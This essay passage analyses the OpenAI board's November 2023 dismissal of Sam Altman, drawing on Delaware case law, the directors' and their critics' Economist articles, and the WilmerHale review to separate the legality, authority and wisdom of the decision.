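The strongest defence of the board starts from its purpose. OpenAI gave a nonprofit board control of the company because it expected commercial pressure on staff, investors and the chief executive to pull the company away from its mission. If the directors had needed those people's agreement, they could have intervened only when nobody objected, which is when intervention is least necessary. OpenAI had deliberately given control to directors who mostly held no shares, and deferring to the staff in November 2023 would have moved the decision to people who were about to sell theirs.

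Disagreement from those people is also poor evidence that the board has gone wrong, because a board that restrains a company can expect to be unpopular there whether its judgment is good or bad. If the directors had treated unpopularity as a reason to stop, they would have abandoned their duty in the cases OpenAI created it for.

Delaware judges have accepted a version of this argument. In *Hockessin Community Center v. Swift* (2012), as the Court of Chancery later recounted, the president of an organisation refused to call a special board meeting, so a director called one without the power to do so. The court upheld the meeting because otherwise, it reasoned, the president's failure to do his duty "would become a veto over Board action". The OpenAI directors faced a similar obstacle, since the chair who normally called their meetings was Altman's closest ally. But every director in *Hockessin*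 had notice of the meeting and could attend, so the ruling supports bypassing an officer who obstructs the board but doesn't support hiding the meeting from him.

Toner and McCauley defended their decision in The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that Altman's behaviour had made it increasingly hard for the board to supervise him, and that senior leaders had privately told the directors of a "toxic culture of lying". They left open whether such conduct would require other companies to remove a chief executive, but stood by the dismissal because OpenAI's board had a particular duty to provide independent oversight and protect a public mission.

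Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine a few days later. They rejected the two women's account, relied on the WilmerHale review, and wrote that they had found Altman forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact with the company. But Altman had just survived a dismissal and knew that people were watching him, so his behavior in those months is weak evidence about how he had treated a different board the year before.

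Toner and McCauley conclude in their article that companies like OpenAI cannot reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit, and that governments must regulate them. This is a considerable concession from two people who had used their power to dismiss the chief executive. Foley & Lardner drew a related lesson when they advised clients not to confuse legal control with actual power. The board had the authority to remove Altman on a Friday, but could not stop him from returning by the following Wednesday.

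The argument from the board's purpose shows that the directors didn't need permission, but it does less to justify how they made the decision. A judge needs nobody's agreement to pass sentence but still hears the defence first. A board can likewise ignore the wishes of everyone with a stake in the outcome and still take their evidence seriously. A board created to act against powerful people has a special reason to take that evidence seriously, because those people will look for any weakness in its case. The risk that Altman would block the decision excused the directors for postponing a hearing, but not for leaving claims unchecked.

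### Three questions in one accusation

People who called the board unilateral in November 2023 were often making several accusations at once, and people who replied that it had the authority were answering only some of them. The accusations are easier to assess separately:

| Question | What decides it | Altman's dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Was the act valid? | The statute, the certificate, the bylaws and a court's view of fairness | Probably, though no judge has ruled and the order of the paperwork is unclear |
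| Was the board entitled to decide alone? | The purpose for which it held the power, and what others had agreed to | Yes as regards staff and investors; less clearly as regards Altman and Brockman, who were fellow directors |
| Did it judge well? | The evidence available, how carefully the directors tested it and the likely consequences | It prepared badly; whether it was right about Altman remains in dispute |

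Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A defender of the board might concede that the directors signed the papers in the wrong order but insist that they were right about Altman. A critic might grant that they had both the power and the right to act alone but think they undermined a sound case by failing to prepare. WilmerHale's summary addresses two of the questions, accepting the board's discretion and listing faults in the process, but largely leaves aside whether the decision was right.

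Courts routinely treat a board's legal authority and the merits of its decision as separate questions. The Delaware Supreme Court let Klaassen's dismissal stand without approving of how his colleagues carried it out. At Altumind, the judge kept two officers in their jobs without considering whether they were good at them.
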